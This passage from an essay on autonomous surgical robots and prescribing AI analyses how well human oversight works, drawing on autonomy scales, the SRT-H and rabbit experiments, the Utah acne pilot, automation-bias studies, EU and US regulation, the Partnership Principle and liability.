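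| 1: assistance | Steadies the instrument or resists movement towards fragile tissue | Performs the whole operation with help |
| 2: task autonomy | Handles a limited task, such as moving the camera | Operates and delegates single tasks |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Carries out a plan within limits set beforehand | Sets or chooses the plan, then watches |
| 4: high autonomy | Plans and performs most of the procedure | Supervises and steps in if necessary |
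| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole procedure | Has no active part in the operation |

AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue, is at level 3. The surgeon marks the area to remove and sets the angle and depth, and the robot cannot go outside those limits. The surgeon therefore both approves the plan and watches the operation. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expect that even with robots at the top of the scale, staff will position patients and care for them before surgery.

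Khanna and colleagues cite a review of robots cleared for use in the United States, which found four at level 2, three at level 3, none higher, and nearly all the others at level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, however, puts most commercial systems at level 0. Experts also disagree about the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues place it at level 2 because the surgeon controls it from a console, while others place it at level 0 for the same reason.

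The scale also measures only who does the work, not how much harm a mistake could do. A level 2 robot that aims a camera can do little damage by itself, but one that independently clips arteries could kill someone. A hospital deciding how closely to supervise a robot needs to consider both.

### The gallbladder experiments

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to perform one stage of gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs, without anyone controlling its instruments. This stage requires closing the artery and duct connected to the gallbladder with clips, then cutting between the clips.

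The robot learned by imitation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the team recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 pig tissues and divided the recordings into roughly 16,000 short, labelled sequences. One program processes the latest images every three seconds and writes an instruction in ordinary English, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. Another turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the first program detects a mistake, it issues a correction instead, such as to move the right arm to the right. The team recorded people recovering from mistakes so that the robot could learn to do the same.

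The surgical robot SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that it corrected itself about six times per operation and rates it at level 4. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools. The robot was nearly 41% slower than the one surgeon the team compared it with, but it moved more smoothly. Axel Krieger, who led the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that they could intervene.

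Eight successes are too few to show that the robot is safe. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing.

SRT-H's self-corrections make it harder to supervise. A surgeon can override the robot by voice or touchscreen, but has to judge whether it is about to correct a mistake or has missed it. A surgeon who steps in every time will interrupt about six harmless recoveries per operation, while one who learns to wait may wait too long. Displaying the robot's next instruction would help the surgeon see whether a correction was coming.

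### Living animals and patients

Later experiments used live animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits. They trained a two-armed robot on these demonstrations, and it then tried to remove the appendix from four other rabbits. It succeeded in three, and a safety limit stopped the fourth attempt.

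The surgeon had to tell the robot when to move from one stage to the next, because the program that was supposed to recognise the stages did not work with the camera used in the operations. Before the robot could apply the current that cuts tissue, it had to pass five checks. For example, its program had to request the current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, and an operator had to release a lock. The lock is a useful form of approval because it restricts only the most dangerous act, so the robot can make its other movements without waiting.

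Yee and colleagues also found that the program versions that copied recorded movements most accurately tended to behave less safely when controlling a simulated robot. A reviewer who only compared a robot's proposed movements with a surgeon's could therefore approve a less safe version.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that an AI system held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. *No Hands on Deck*, by the law firm Mewburn Ellis, describes a robot called Toumai that removed a pig's gallbladder and completed 88% of the steps on the first attempt. Its maker has no approval to use this system on people.

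Bone surgery has gone further, because bone keeps its shape and a scan can map it in advance. In July 2025, Monogram Technologies said it had completed the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw on a patient, in Ahmedabad, India, according to MedTech Dive. It was part of a trial that will cover 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Completes Acquisition of Monogram Technologies* reports that a semi-autonomous version already has US clearance and should go on sale by early 2027.

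Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026).

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Software that prescribes drugs faces fewer physical obstacles than a surgical robot, and Utah is already reducing human oversight of it in stages. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from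 a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

These checks should catch common mistakes. If the AI chose badly for 5% of patients, the physician would expect about five bad prescriptions among the first 100, with only a 0.6% chance of seeing none.

Rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a serious reaction that a better choice of treatment would have avoided. The chance that the first 500 patients include at least one such case is about 5%, and it would take about 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95%.

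The physician would find such cases very slowly through the weekly sample. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician checked 50 at random, a harmful one would turn up in the sample about once every 200 weeks. In that time, the AI would have written 200,000 prescriptions and harmed about 20 people. The physician might also miss the harmful prescription when it did turn up, because a prescription can look reasonable on the day it is written and cause a reaction a week later.

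The pilot could find rare harms much sooner by following up with patients instead of sampling prescriptions. If it messaged every patient two weeks later to ask about side effects, and half of those with a serious reaction replied, the physician would hear of a case about every 20 weeks. The physician could also check every patient with a known risk factor, such as pregnancy or a past allergic reaction.

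Reviewing a random sample of an AI's prescriptions is probably adequate for acne creams, since most of the likely harms are mild and end when treatment stops. It would be a poor way to supervise an AI that started patients on blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding.

### How overseers fail

The handover rule depends heavily on *c*, the chance that a person corrects the machine's mistake. Experts often do badly as overseers, though designers may assume that an overseer's expertise makes *c* high.

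Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
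| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group accepted many of the wrong suggestions. If the surgeon checking tomorrow's plan caught 20% of mistakes instead of 80%, the harm prevented would fall from 8 to 2, and approval would still be worthwhile, but barely. When there are hours to spare, one remedy is for the doctor to record a decision before seeing the machine's.

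People also take time to regain control of a machine. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take back control of a simulated car when there was no emergency. They typically needed about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took about 26 seconds. A surgeon standing beside the patient may be faster or slower, but a robot that needs someone to take over within two seconds should not rely on a surgeon or a driver to do it.

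Frequent alarms make overseers less attentive, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units in 31 days, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms they checked, 89% were false. A nurse who answered every alarm immediately would have little time for anything else. Every unnecessary handover therefore lowers the chance that the next one gets proper attention, which is a reason to set the threshold higher than the formula gives for a single case.

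A slower problem is that doctors who use AI may lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% when they worked without the AI. The study did not assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

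Hospitals can preserve surgeons' skills by having them do some operations by hand, but those patients may get slightly worse care. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations a year, with complications in 2% of those done by robot and 3% of those done by hand. Doing 100 by hand causes one extra complication. If the robot fails during 1% of the other 900, surgeons have to take over nine times. If practice reduces the complication rate of a takeover from 50% to 20%, it prevents about three complications. Doing some operations by hand is worthwhile on these figures, but it would not be if the robot failed only once in a thousand operations. Patients would also have to know about the arrangement and agree to it.

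Supervising a machine can still be easier than doing its work. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that surgeons found their workload lighter when an AI controlled the camera throughout operations on living subjects than when a human assistant did. The lighter workload may help surgeons notice more, at least until the robot becomes so reliable that their attention drifts.

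### Machines that outperform their overseers

Even alert overseers could fail, because the machine may be better at the task. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

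Suppose a physician reviews the AI's diagnoses in the hard cases, and the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 cases, the AI is right and the physician wrong in 53, and the reverse is true in 6. A physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would correct 6 wrong diagnoses but replace 53 correct ones with wrong ones.

An earlier experiment suggests that giving doctors a capable AI does not guarantee that they will use it well. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The physicians' typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

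Khanna and colleagues argue that surgeons have practical knowledge that AI may never be able to replicate. People used to say the same about clinical judgment in diagnosis, and Microsoft's results with MAI-DxO make that claim look doubtful. The results are less relevant to surgery, because MAI-DxO did not have to feel tissue or control bleeding.

The study has other limits. The answers in a simulated case are clear, whereas a real patient may be confused or forget a symptom. Hard cases chosen for a journal are a poor sample of ordinary practice, where many patients have nothing seriously wrong and needless tests do harm. Specialists might have done better than generalists on cases in their own fields. The study compared physicians with the AI, so it did not measure how well a physician could catch the AI's mistakes.

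Catching a mistake can be much easier than making the diagnosis. A doctor who could not have identified a rare disease may still notice that the proposed drug would kill a patient with kidney failure. The overseer should therefore have a specific reason to overrule the machine, such as a fact it lacked, not just a different opinion.

A check can also help even if no one has better judgment than the machine. Suppose an AI diagnoses a cancer that requires removing an organ, and it is wrong in 17% of such cases. A needless removal has a harm score of 100. A biopsy, which tests a small piece of the tissue, has a harm score of 2 and would reveal 90% of the errors. The hospital should require a biopsy before surgery because it would prevent an expected harm of 15.3 (17% × 90% × 100), which is more than the 2 it causes.

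When a machine outperforms its overseers, requiring them to approve every act becomes hard to justify, but monitoring and reviewing its work is still justified. Thousands of copies of the same program can share a fault that no single physician would notice. A team that compared results across hospitals could detect the fault and switch the program off everywhere, even if no one on the team could match the program at diagnosis. People also still have to decide what the machine should value, because accurate diagnosis does not settle how much risk a patient should accept.

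### Article 14 and American device rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, such as surgical robots. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

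Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of surgical robots. As passed, the Act applies the article to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028, and in December it proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements.

The article sensibly allows all three forms of oversight, since the right form depends so much on time. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The radiologists were free to disregard the AI's suggestions, but many still followed the wrong ones. A regulator could ask the manufacturer to insert errors during testing and report the share that trained users caught.

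American law has no general equivalent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a moderate-risk (class II) device can usually get clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk (class III) devices normally need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Khanna and colleagues report that most surgical robots licensed in the past decade are in class II, and they suggest that more autonomous ones may belong in class III. That seems right for robots at level 4, since a robot's similarity to one under a surgeon's control is weak evidence of what it will do without that control.

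A US law passed in 2016 exempts software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice. The exemption assumes that doctors who can check the reasons will do so, but the evidence on automation bias suggests that this is optimistic.

### The Partnership Principle

Hutler and colleagues require a doctor's robot to follow the doctor's own duties, based on a wider rule they call the Partnership Principle. Under this principle, a person may work with an autonomous robot on a task only if they know or reasonably believe that the robot will carry it out without violating their own moral, ethical or legal obligations.

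Their practical reason is that partners who follow different rules cannot predict each other. They adapt an example from Immanuel Kant in which a servant lies to a murderer at the door, saying that the owner is out. The owner has in fact just slipped out the back, and the murderer catches him there. Similarly, a surgeon who expects a robot to stop at the first sign of unexpected bleeding may reach for an instrument just as the robot continues cutting. Their moral reason is that people should not escape a duty by passing the task to a person or machine that does not observe it.

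Hutler and colleagues do not think the principle applies everywhere. If a man's robot vacuum cleaner bumps a visitor's toe, he has arguably done nothing wrong, even though he ought not to kick her himself. But if his self-driving car runs over her foot, they hold him morally responsible unless he could reasonably have believed that the car followed the same principles he would have followed as the driver.

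The "reasonably believe" requirement is hard to meet because a surgeon can't determine a neural network's duties from its code, and eight successful gallbladder procedures would be too little evidence. The surgeon has to rely on what the manufacturer discloses and what independent testers find. The principle therefore gives surgeons a reason to refuse any robot whose maker keeps its weights secret.

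The principle would allow a robot that saves more lives by following different rules, unless those rules conflict with the surgeon's duties. For example, the robot may cut along a path that no surgeon would choose and still respect every duty the surgeon has. But if it got better average results by sacrificing some patients for others, the surgeon would have good reason to refuse it.

### Who answers for the harm

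Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues explain that when a robot injures a patient, the manufacturer is usually liable if the machine broke down, and otherwise the surgeon is suspected of carelessness. They cite a study of FDA reports from 2000 to 2013 in which nearly 62% of injuries involved a device malfunction and 7.1% an operator error. Surgeons controlled those robots, so the figures are a poor guide to what autonomous robots will do.

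Autonomy makes it harder to tell whether equipment failure or surgeon error caused an injury. A robot may make a harmful cut by itself after a surgeon chose the task, or a surgeon may make the cut along a path that the robot chose. Nothing has broken in either case, and the surgeon may have acted as any competent colleague would. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose standard terms, modelled on those used in international trade, that would state in advance who is responsible for each part of a robotic operation. Such terms would reduce disputes between hospitals and manufacturers, but a manufacturer with more bargaining power could use them to pass its risks to the hospital. Patients should be able to claim compensation without first working out who is responsible under the contract.

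The person nearest the machine can end up with most of the blame. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame for looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly.

Responsibility should depend on who could realistically have prevented the harm. If a surgical robot gives two seconds' warning and surgeons need five to take over, it is unfair to hold the surgeon responsible for not taking over in time. A manufacturer that relies on surgeons to take over should have to test how often they succeed, including at the end of a long day. If they usually fail, the manufacturer should be held responsible for any resulting injury, because it sold a safeguard that did not work.
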